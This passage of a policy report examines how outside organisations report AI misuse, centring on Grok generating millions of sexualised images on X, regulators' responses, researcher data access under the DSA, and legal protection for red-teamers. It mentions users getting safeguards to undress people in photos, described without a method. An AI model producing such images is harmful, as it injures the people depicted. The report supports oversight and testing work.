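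The announcement did not end the programme elsewhere, but it left fact-checkers abroad unsure of their future, according to HPPR's *Meta built a global fact-checking operation. Will it survive?* (2025). Vera Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, reports that an International Fact-Checking Network survey of 137 such organisations has since found shrinking budgets and staff cuts, even as audiences grew. Meta's withdrawal is an obvious cause, but the US government also cut foreign aid sharply in 2025, and that aid had paid for much work of this kind.

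Meta still directs people to fact-checkers on WhatsApp, where organisations in nearly 50 countries, including the United States, answer messages from users. This helps only people who doubt a voice recording and ask about it.

### Why organisations outside the EU depend on these channels most

Neither a women's group in Nairobi nor the IWF in Britain can apply for trusted flagger status, so both rely on companies' willingness to consider their reports. BVDW (2026), a German association of digital businesses, wants the Commission's final guidelines to leave platforms free to prioritise organisations without the status. That would suit the IWF, but platforms would not be obliged to give it priority.

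According to Internews, Meta's Trusted Partner programme matters most where users seldom report content or report it badly, and where Meta's software does not handle the language well. Poor language coverage can also lead to wrongful removals. The UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders warned Meta in a letter that its moderation could disproportionately affect defenders who post in underrepresented languages. Partners can report such errors and ask Meta to restore a post or account.

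Most countries that have a Trusted Partner have only one or two, so journalists and activists across a country may depend on the same few people to reach Meta. Meta doesn't pay partners for their reports, though it has given donations to about half of those in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Platforms often expect organisations to translate the content into English and explain the context, as Jahangir and colleagues describe. Without that help, a reviewer in California may not recognise a death threat that would be clear to anyone in the town where it was made.

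Some partners also take risks by reporting. If the government is behind a smear campaign, a partner that reports it may fear that Meta's local policy staff, who deal with that government, will see who complained. Meta does not publish its list of partners, partly for this reason. The EU publishes its list of trusted flaggers, which is good for accountability, but publishing a similar list could endanger organisations in an authoritarian country.

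Jahangir and colleagues feared that platforms would serve EU flaggers first and leave others waiting. Meta's figures cannot show whether this has happened because they end in June 2024. A month earlier, there was still only one official trusted flagger, a Finnish anti-piracy centre (Goldberger, 2024, *Europe's Digital Services Act*). However, Meta's service through the same channel differed greatly between Ukraine and Ethiopia. Internews attributes this to how Meta allocates its resources, and Meta could also allocate them unequally between EU and other organisations.

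### What AI developers offer

An IWF analyst may find an abuse image whose metadata identifies the AI service that made it. The website showing the image can delete it, but only the service's developer can close the user's account, check what else that person generated and repair the safeguard that failed. The analyst therefore needs a contact at the developer who will respond.

Radel-Cormann names voluntary schemes run by YouTube, Meta, Snapchat and JeuxVideo.com, all of which host content that users publish. None belongs to a stand-alone chatbot or image generator. Google and Meta both develop AI models, but their schemes mainly deal with what users post. Google describes its scheme as covering "certain of our products and services", without specifying whether these include its Gemini chatbot. Meta describes its programme as a channel for concerns about Facebook and Instagram. Partners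 can report a fake nude on Instagram whatever tool made it, but neither company's description includes a priority route for reporting a chatbot that produces such images on request.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of misuse from anyone, by web form or email. This is useful, but a hotline that has verified a hundred images is in the same position as a user with a single complaint. Reports about flaws in a model also raise questions about access and legal protection for the people who test it.

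Reporting from AI companies to civil society organisations is better established than the reverse, because of the US duty to report to NCMEC. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. Google's and Meta's published totals for their partner schemes don't show how many reports hotlines sent about an AI product, how quickly the company answered or how many accounts it closed.

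AI developers also work with child protection organisations on detection. In April 2024 ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Stability AI, signed child safety principles from the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They promised, among other things, to keep abuse images out of their training data. Stability AI, which develops the Stable Diffusion image models, has also joined the IWF, whose members can use its hash lists. Google offers qualifying organisations two free detection tools and says partners use them to process billions of files a year.

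Hash lists catch only known images, so a developer still needs analysts to report new ones that its model has made. Even a fast reporting channel would achieve little if the image came from an open-weight model, because the developer would have no account to close and could improve only the next version while people kept using the old one.

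## How outside evidence leads to action by regulators: the Grok case

Notices and voluntary channels help little when the company's own product makes the images, so outsiders have to turn to the press or a regulator. The best-documented example is Grok, made by xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time.

Grok has an account on X. Anyone can tag it in a reply to another person's photo and ask for an altered version, which the account then posts publicly. In the last days of 2025, huge numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in photos.

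### From the first requests to the EU investigation

People had misused Grok in this way for months. xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website in August 2025, and *Grok and @grok on X*, a risk assessment by the US non-profit Common Sense Media, traces sexual deepfakes from Grok's X account back to that summer. PoliticsHome reported that more than 30 British MPs and peers urged Ofcom in November to investigate whether X was breaking the Online Safety Act.

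On 29 December X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos, according to The Independent. Two days later Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), a New York Times article, that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

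The French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, after two members of parliament raised the matter. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". The post was weak evidence that anyone at xAI was dealing with the problem, since the model generates the account's replies to users.

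On Monday 5 January Ofcom contacted X and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. The same day AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, published the first large-scale analysis of the images. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief AI Forensics published later that month, records that the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. X then limited the account's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ).

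On 12 January Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation, a week after its first contact with the company. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok at about the same time. Around 15 January X said that it would no longer let anyone use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The Commission opened its own proceedings on 26 January.

### What 20,000 images can show

AI Forensics collected its data on 2 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned the Grok account, at least a quarter of which requested images. It also covers 20,000 images that the account made over the same period for about 8,500 users. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to estimate the sex, age and clothing of the people in them. In 53% of the images, someone was in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of these people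 appeared to be women. In 2% of the images, someone appeared to be 18 or younger.

Sampling error is small in a random sample of this size. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.02 × 0.98 / 20,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true share would lie between 1.8% and 2.2%. Rounding adds more uncertainty than sampling, because 2% of the sample is 400 images, but a published figure of 2% could represent anywhere from 300 to 500.

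Bouchaud says that the collection used no content filter and was not exhaustive, but does not say that the sample was random. If the collection method favoured popular posts, the most provocative pictures may be overrepresented. Images that users or X had deleted by 2 January are missing. The eight days also fall mostly before the surge that followed Musk's post, so the sample is less informative about the worst week. Some users asked for many images. If all of one user's images were alike, the sample would be equivalent to about 8,500 independent items, which would widen the margin of error to 0.3 percentage points.

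Errors in judging age could matter much more. If Gemini mistook one in every 100 adults for a teenager, it would produce about 196 false cases, nearly half of the 400. This is a real risk because the median estimated age of the women was 22.5, close to the boundary. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and confirmed the figures for clothing, but a sample of that size would include only about two apparent minors.

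The 2% is also easy to misread because it includes every picture of someone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud reviewed these pictures and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the whole sample. Some of the children looked younger than five. In most of the other examples, teenagers had posted a photo of themselves with a harmless request, and other users then asked for something sexual or degrading.

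The policy brief that followed was less careful. It describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images. It also states that 83% of the people making requests appeared male, without mentioning that this figure is based on the 30% of profile pictures that showed a face. Neither slip changes the main finding, but a regulator relying on the brief alone would have got both points wrong.

### Three million images or 1.8 million

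The best-known figure came on 22 January from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. The CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The US government has sanctioned the CCDH's chief executive, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*.

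CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that the account had posted since 29 December. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of children, then multiplied both counts by about 231 to estimate the totals. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the estimates as 3,002,712 and 23,338. Sampling error could shift the first estimate by about 30,000 either way. The second has a proportionally wider range, about 19,000 to 28,000, because it is based on only 101 images.

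Conger and colleagues separately estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or at least 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. They used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

| | AI Forensics | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
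| Dates | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | People in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual | Sexualised images of women |
| Share | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Scaled total | None | About 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |

The two estimates differ by 1.2 million mostly because they use different definitions. CCDH included men and children and counted any swimwear, while the newspaper counted only women and chose a cautious threshold. CCDH's period was also two days longer, but applying its 65% rate to the newspaper's 4.4 million images would still give nearly 2.9 million. An ordinary reader would probably accept 1.8 million as a safe minimum for sexualised images of women, and 3 million is a fair estimate under a broad definition.

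Neither number measures how many images were made without consent. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so it could not tell whether the person in a picture had requested it. Its definition would include the picture of Musk in a bikini.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, overstates CCDH's estimate for children by writing that X users generated "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and it covered sexualised images, which may or may not be illegal depending on the picture and the country. Even the lower end of the range, 19,000 in 11 days, is more than twice the number of AI-made images and videos that the IWF identified in all of 2025, though the two organisations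 applied different standards.

### What victims, journalists, watchdogs and hotlines added

Victims were the first to know about the misuse, and only they could say that they had not consented. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January about a sexualised picture of herself. Some later went to court. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued, and an abuse survivor alleges that Grok used photos of her to make new illegal images. Musk denies having known that Grok ever produced naked images of minors (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*).

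Journalists turned individual complaints into a public scandal and kept testing the product after X had announced its fixes. On 7 January, Wired and AI Forensics showed that Grok's website, which most coverage had ignored, would make far more explicit material than the X account. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures when users said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

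The watchdog AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. This independent check showed that X's changes had largely worked on the public account. AI Forensics then analysed 2,000 users' conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and passed suspected images of minors to the French regulators and to Point de Contact.

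That handover shows why hotlines were needed too. A research group can count pictures of girls in bikinis, but unlike a hotline, it cannot safely keep or circulate material that may be criminal, and it is not trained to grade it. The IWF said in early January that its analysts had found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users claimed to have made them with Grok. AI Forensics' collection of public posts could not have included those images.

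The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's hotline, published findings about X in September, but press accounts of them differ. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the centre found Grok still generates banned material. *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, a Hungarian article in PCWPlus about the same findings, reports that X has reined in Grok but failed to control what users post. Both report that abuse material was still on X eight months after the scandal.

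### Where the cases stand

Ofcom's investigation is still open. The regulator can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it must first issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. It had not issued one as of 14 October, according to the latest update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

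The October update also narrowed the case. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X. This fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it. Ofcom then set aside the duties specific to children and focused on illegal content, which includes intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. It made no finding on the duties it set aside and may return to them.

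Ofcom has also sought its own evidence. It used its legal powers to demand information, and in February it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts that it controls, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). But on 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

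The Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about it. Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok into its service, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before doing so. The Commission does not need a watchdog's estimate to determine whether X sent that document. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

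These proceedings, like Ofcom's, are limited to Grok inside X. Grok's own website and app fall largely outside the DSA. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June Wired could still find dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on the website. An EU ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December, may close part of this gap. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the solution when the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones.

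In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, in November. They allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its products and failed to stop the images from spreading (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). X replied with a long statement about protecting children.

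Investigators acted within days, but almost a year later neither of the two main regulators has decided whether X broke the law. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because X has a right to reply and would challenge a poorly argued decision in court. Until the regulators decide, the restrictions on Grok are the ones X chose.

### Complaints and super-complaints

Organisations can give evidence to a regulator by publishing it or emailing it, and most of the evidence about Grok seems to have reached regulators this way. There are also two formal routes, which require the regulator to consider the evidence it receives.

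Article 53 of the DSA lets users, or a non-profit they authorise, complain that a service has broken the law. The complaint goes to the Digital Services Coordinator in the user's country, which assesses it and, where appropriate, sends it to the Coordinator in the country where the company is established, which for X is Ireland. Both sides have a right to be heard and to be told how the complaint is progressing, but the article sets no deadline for a decision.

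The Irish regulator can take up some complaints about X, such as one that the network ignored a woman's notice about a fake nude. But only the European Commission can enforce X's duty to assess the risks of Grok, because it alone supervises the largest platforms' obligations on systemic risk. An organisation with evidence about a whole product therefore has good reason to write directly to the Commission.

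In February 2024, European Digital Rights and three other groups complained to the European Commission that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by sensitive traits inferred from the groups they had joined. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information in March, and in June the company withdrew the feature across the EU. The case shows that a well-documented complaint can work within months and without a fine, although it did not involve AI misuse. The German consumer federation's complaint about Google, which went to the national Coordinator, has produced no comparable result so far.

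Britain's Online Safety Act created the super-complaint, which lets an approved organisation ask Ofcom to look at a harmful feature or practice instead of a single post. The organisation must represent users or the public and be independent of the companies Ofcom regulates. A complaint about a single company is admissible only if it is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people, and a complaint about 1.8 million images would probably meet that test. Ofcom must publish a response, and the whole process takes about four months.

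The super-complaint route opened on 31 December 2025, the day Musk posted his picture, which was too late to matter in the first weeks. Neither Ofcom's announcement of the Grok investigation nor its case page mentions a super-complaint. A super-complaint would also have been slower than Ofcom's own action, since Ofcom opened the case a week after contacting X. The route is better suited to a harm that builds up without making headlines, such as nudify adverts that return month after month.

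Ordinary reports from organisations can also influence a regulator. In a separate case about hate and terrorist content, some organisations told Ofcom that they had reported many suspect posts to X without learning whether anyone had received or acted on the reports. In May Ofcom (2026) accepted a commitment from X to consult experts about its reporting systems, and gave the organisations' concerns as the reason. This links outside evidence to a regulator's decision more clearly than anything in the Grok case.

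### Who was first, and whether X needed telling

In their documents, the regulators do not credit any organisation with starting the Grok investigations. Ofcom cited "deeply concerning reports" without naming their source, and the Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised" without naming its evidence. Ofcom contacted X on the day that AI Forensics published, three days after the French investigation began, so the first official steps responded to victims, politicians and the press. CCDH published its estimate ten days after Ofcom opened its case and only four days before the Commission opened its own, too late to have been the main cause of either.

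Without the watchdogs, there would probably still have been investigations. But the public would not have known that the images ran into the millions, or that the share of people shown in minimal attire fell sharply after X changed its safeguards, because X published neither fact, although it could have.

The company had better data than any of them. Its servers held every prompt, every image and the account behind each request, so it could quickly have counted what CCDH had to estimate. Users also didn't disguise what they wanted. Bouchaud found that "bikini", "remove" and "clothing" were among the most common words in their prompts, which a simple word filter would have caught.

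However, according to Vergnolle, Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. The steep fall in mid-January shows that X could restrain the account once it decided to. X limited the tool to paying users at almost the same time as Ofcom's deadline expired, which suggests that the regulator's pressure helped. But bad press, the blocks in Asia and the threat of lawsuits were also pushing X to act, so nobody outside the company can say which pressure was decisive.

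Dealing with the images one notice at a time would have been impractical. At their 2025 pace, Point de Contact's four lawyers would need nearly 38 years to process 3 million images.

Few cases are this easy for outsiders to see. Every image from the account was public, on a network that thousands of journalists use, and researchers could collect them in bulk, a few weeks after the Commission had fined X, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. (The EU has since accepted X's proposed remedies, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).)

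Shultz, Heumann and colleagues found in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) that most sexual deepfakes of politicians are on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to this material, including one in six of the women. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Many of the others had a page with their name and portrait next to a link to a nudify app, or turned up only in search results for pages that no longer worked. The researchers object that EU rules leave victims to find and report such images themselves, and want regulators to investigate without waiting for a complaint.

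## Access to platform data and to AI models

Researchers could count Grok's images because the account posted them publicly. To study AI misuse elsewhere, a watchdog usually needs both data on what circulates and access to the system that made it. With the data, it can find out how many people a harm reaches and whether a platform's measures reduce it. It also has to test the system, because a count of images cannot show whether the system would still make them.

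Platform data or model access alone can mislead. If the number of fake nudes on a social network halves in a month, the image generator may have started refusing such requests, or its users may have moved to private groups. A tester who repeats last month's prompts can find out which is more likely. But a tester who gets a nude picture out of a chatbot on the fortieth attempt has found a real flaw and can't tell from that test whether anyone else has found it.

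Platform data is stored on a company's servers, so outsiders can get it only if the company shares it or lets them collect it. Anyone can open an account with a chatbot, but testing it may break the company's rules or the criminal law.

### Two routes to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. It applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large (European Commission, *FAQs*, 2025). The research must concern the systemic risks that these services create, such as the spread of illegal content.

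| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can get | What the service already shows publicly | What only the company can see, such as its moderation records |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | "Vetted" researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the platform is established |

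According to ANCOM's *Researchers' access to data*, the public route is open to researchers at non-profit bodies and associations who meet four of the conditions for vetted status. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, keep the data secure and request only the data the project needs.

The internal route is harder for civil society organisations. Applicants must also be affiliated with a research organisation as defined in EU copyright law, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* That definition covers universities and other bodies whose main purpose is research and which work on a non-profit basis or in the public interest. Under the DSA's preamble, it may also include civil society organisations that do scientific research in support of a public interest mission. A body such as AI Forensics, which exists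 to investigate platforms, therefore has a good case for qualifying. A hotline whose analysts grade images probably does not, unless it works with a university. Vetted researchers must also commit to publishing their results, according to HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*.

Neither route helps with casework. A charity cannot use Article 40 to find out who posted a fake nude of a client, because the article grants access only for research. It also does not cover the small offshore sites that host most sexual deepfakes of politicians, or a nudify app with a few hundred thousand users.

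Platforms' internal data could, however, fill the gap in the public records of notices. A vetted researcher could ask a platform how many items its own software had marked before trusted flaggers reported them.

Article 40 also covers very large search engines, so researchers should be able to ask OpenAI for data on ChatGPT once the duties from its designation apply, around the start of 2027. Access to public data will probably yield little, since chatbot conversations are private. Access to internal data could show how often users ask for sexual images of real people and how often the system refuses, but it would involve some of the most sensitive data any company holds.

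### Forty-nine applications

Researchers have been able to apply for vetted access since 28 October 2025, when the Commission opened an online portal. They can apply to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment, or directly to the coordinator in the country where the platform is established, which decides in both cases. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply in their own country first because it expects so many applications, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

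The Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A day later, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained any data. A Commission official told her that the process was improving as guidance developed.

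One refusal shows how demanding the process is. A team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, and two of its members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work. The application was refused on 19 February, after about 80 working days. It failed on five of seven points, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers, given enough detail to show that it was independent of commercial interests, or shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential.

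Some of this is normal for a new procedure, and later applicants can learn from the refusal. But if people who helped think through the rules could not satisfy them, a watchdog with five staff and no data protection officer will struggle. The number of applications is also low, at fewer than two a week across the EU. Many researchers may be waiting to see whether anyone succeeds before they spend weeks on the forms.

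The public route has produced results, but they vary by company. X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to snurb.info, a blog on internet research. The blog draws on platforms' reports to the EU and a tracker from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. The exact shares are uncertain because the tracker relies on what researchers choose to report, and the two companies may have received applications of different quality. Differences between applicants alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The blog also notes that application forms vary considerably, and that some ask for much more than Article 40 requires.

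### X's fine and its appeal

The Commission has enforced the public-data route against X. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, in the first decision to find a breach of the DSA. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2025) lists three breaches. X sold its blue checkmark without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, which misled users about which accounts were genuine. Its public archive of adverts lacked key information, such as who had paid. X also failed to give researchers effective access to public data.

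The Commission objected to both X's rules and its procedure for giving researchers access to public data. According to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X's terms of service bar scraping, the automatic collection of public posts, and its official application process creates further obstacles for researchers. This matters for AI misuse because studies like those of Grok need tens of thousands of posts, too many to copy by hand.

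X offered remedies, which the EU has accepted, but is still challenging the decision. On 16 February 2026, X and its owners brought three cases at the EU's General Court, one by X and its holding company, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Elon Musk, as heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reported. These are the first legal challenges to a DSA fine and are still pending.

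The arguments in the second case are public. *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists eight grounds on which X.AI Holdings wants the court to annul the decision. In the seventh, the company argues that the Commission read Article 40(12), on researchers' access to data, too broadly and imposed duties on the scope and manner of access that the article does not contain. The point is arguable because Article 40(12) requires access to public data without mentioning scraping. If the court agreed with the company, platforms would have more freedom to decide how researchers get public data, and an organisation that X turned down would have a weaker complaint.

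The court could overturn the fine on several of the other grounds without ruling on research access. X.AI Holdings argues that it does not provide the social network and should not have been held liable for it, and that the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) reported in *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal* that X has also complained that the conditions for seeing the file made it hard to prepare a defence. A victory on those points would embarrass the Commission but leave researchers' rights under Article 40 unchanged.

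### When the test itself is a crime

The most direct way to test whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material is to prompt it to do so, but if the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. British law has no general exception for safety testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that developers therefore cannot check whether their own safeguards work. A minister told the House of Lords that both developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

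The IWF has run into this limit. Over two months in 2025, its analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-made abuse images on one website of chatbot characters, where users could choose from galleries of the pictures. They later found chatbot pages on the open web that displayed images of known victims. They could not test whether the chatbots had generated the pictures, because doing so "sits beyond our current legal remit", according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026). The answer mattered because deleting the images would deal with most of the problem if the site's owner had uploaded them, but if the chatbots had made them, new ones would appear as long as the site was running.

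On 12 November 2025 the British government announced that it would let ministers authorise testers of AI models, including AI developers and charities such as the IWF (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent. Its coverage of intimate images matters less for civil society organisations, since someone testing a nudify app can usually find an adult who agrees to the use of a photo. Testers have no similar legal workaround for images of children.

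Parliament has since passed the measure. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June 2026, gives ministers the power to create a defence for testers through regulations, which both houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers can then authorise particular organisations. No such regulations appear to have been made, so it seems that nobody can yet rely on the defence, more than a year after the announcement. The law firm DWF warned in July that much of the Act depended on further regulations (DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026)).

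The same Act will make some testing riskier. Section 72 creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a model adapted to generate child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Such models were still legal to possess in May, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and section 72 was not in force in August. Once it is, an analyst who saves one of the customised models that circulate on dark web forums could commit an offence just by having the file. The Act gives a defence to anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime, and a hotline would have a strong claim to it. But the defence is raised in court after a charge, so it reassures a charity's trustees less than advance authorisation would. It would be sensible to have the testing regulations ready before section 72 takes effect.

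Even a working scheme would leave gaps. It would remove the threat of prosecution, but the Act does not require developers to test their models or give outside testers access. An authorised hotline could run an open-weight model on its own computers as often as it liked, but a company could still close the hotline's account on a hosted service. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, some campaigners have argued that the measure does not go far enough. The Act also allows ministers to charge fees to recover the cost of the scheme, which might burden a small charity but would hardly affect a large developer.

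### Terms of service and promises not to sue

Most tests of AI systems involve nothing illegal. A consumer group might check whether a chatbot will write a convincing fake message from a bank, and a fact-checker might ask a voice generator for a politician's voice. The main risk for these testers is breaching the company's terms of service, which often forbid such requests whatever the reason. AI companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

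*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) sets out the main proposal for protecting testers, under which developers would make two commitments. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Under a legal safe harbor, developers would not sue people who do good-faith research in the public interest and follow the established practice for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, they would not close those people's accounts. The technical safe harbor probably matters more day to day, because companies rarely sue researchers, while an automatic filter can close an account within minutes and end a project.

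The difficult part is deciding who acted in good faith, and the proposal's most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a web version of the proposal from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves at the time. A promise of protection would not much reassure a watchdog about to publish something embarrassing if the company could withdraw it by calling the watchdog's work malicious.

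Companies have made limited progress. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though "academic" poorly describes the work of a hotline or consumer group. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed deliberate stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. Most other protections covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into an account, so they did not extend to nudified photos. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

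In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their systems, published a standard safe harbor that any organisation can adopt. Adopters promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers who face claims from others. The safe harbor covers only systems the adopter owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

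A standard text is useful because a small organisation can't afford a lawyer to read ten different policies. But the companies that adopt it will probably be those that already take reports of flaws seriously. The owner of a nudify app has no reason to sign. No company can exempt a tester from criminal law, so a safe harbor of this kind would not help the IWF with child abuse images.

Legislation could bind companies that do not act voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists, a US non-profit, proposed that Congress create a safe harbor for research on generative AI and pay rewards for finding safety flaws. It noted that leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to report problems, but that few had done much to keep that promise a year later.

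Protection for testers is of limited use if nobody acts on what they find. Software companies have long had a routine in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the company gets time to fix it, and the finder then publishes. AI has no equally settled practice, as Stanford HAI notes. In 2025, Longpre and several co-authors proposed a common way to report flaws in AI models. A hotline analyst who learns that a certain wording gets past one image generator's safeguards has good reason to suspect that it works on others too. With a shared form, the analyst could record the model, its version, the date and how often the request succeeded, and send one report to every developer concerned. Reports about child abuse images would need a special rule, since the best evidence of the flaw is an image that the finder must not keep or send.

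### Privacy, security and abuse of access

Companies and regulators have good reasons to be careful about both kinds of access. Platform data describes people who never agreed to take part in research. In a study of fake nudes, they include victims, whose pictures could leak from any copy of the dataset. Coimisiún na Meán must weigh data protection law, the company's confidentiality and the security of the data before it approves a request, and it can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. A platform has 15 days to ask the Coordinator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would create serious security weaknesses or expose trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs.

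These safeguards are reasonable, but they cost a charity with four employees about as much as they cost a large university. The charity can meet them most easily by working with a university that already has secure servers, but it then depends on finding an academic interested in the same question.

The main worry about access to AI models is that offenders will excuse requests for abuse images by claiming to be testers, since a developer cannot see who made a request or why. The British scheme therefore approves testers in advance. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, and make it an offence to break the rules. The government also planned a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

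Requiring approval before testing is right for child abuse images, because the material is illegal and few organisations need to handle it, but it would be a mistake for ordinary misuse. The journalists who showed in January that Grok's website made far more explicit pictures than its X account could not have waited months for a permit. For tests like theirs, it makes more sense to judge testers afterwards by whether they kept the material private, avoided harming real people and told the company what they found.

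### What the EU's AI Act gives outsiders

The AI Act does not give civil society organisations a right to test AI models. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and may appoint independent experts to do so. A civil society organisation could therefore take part only if the Commission appointed it.

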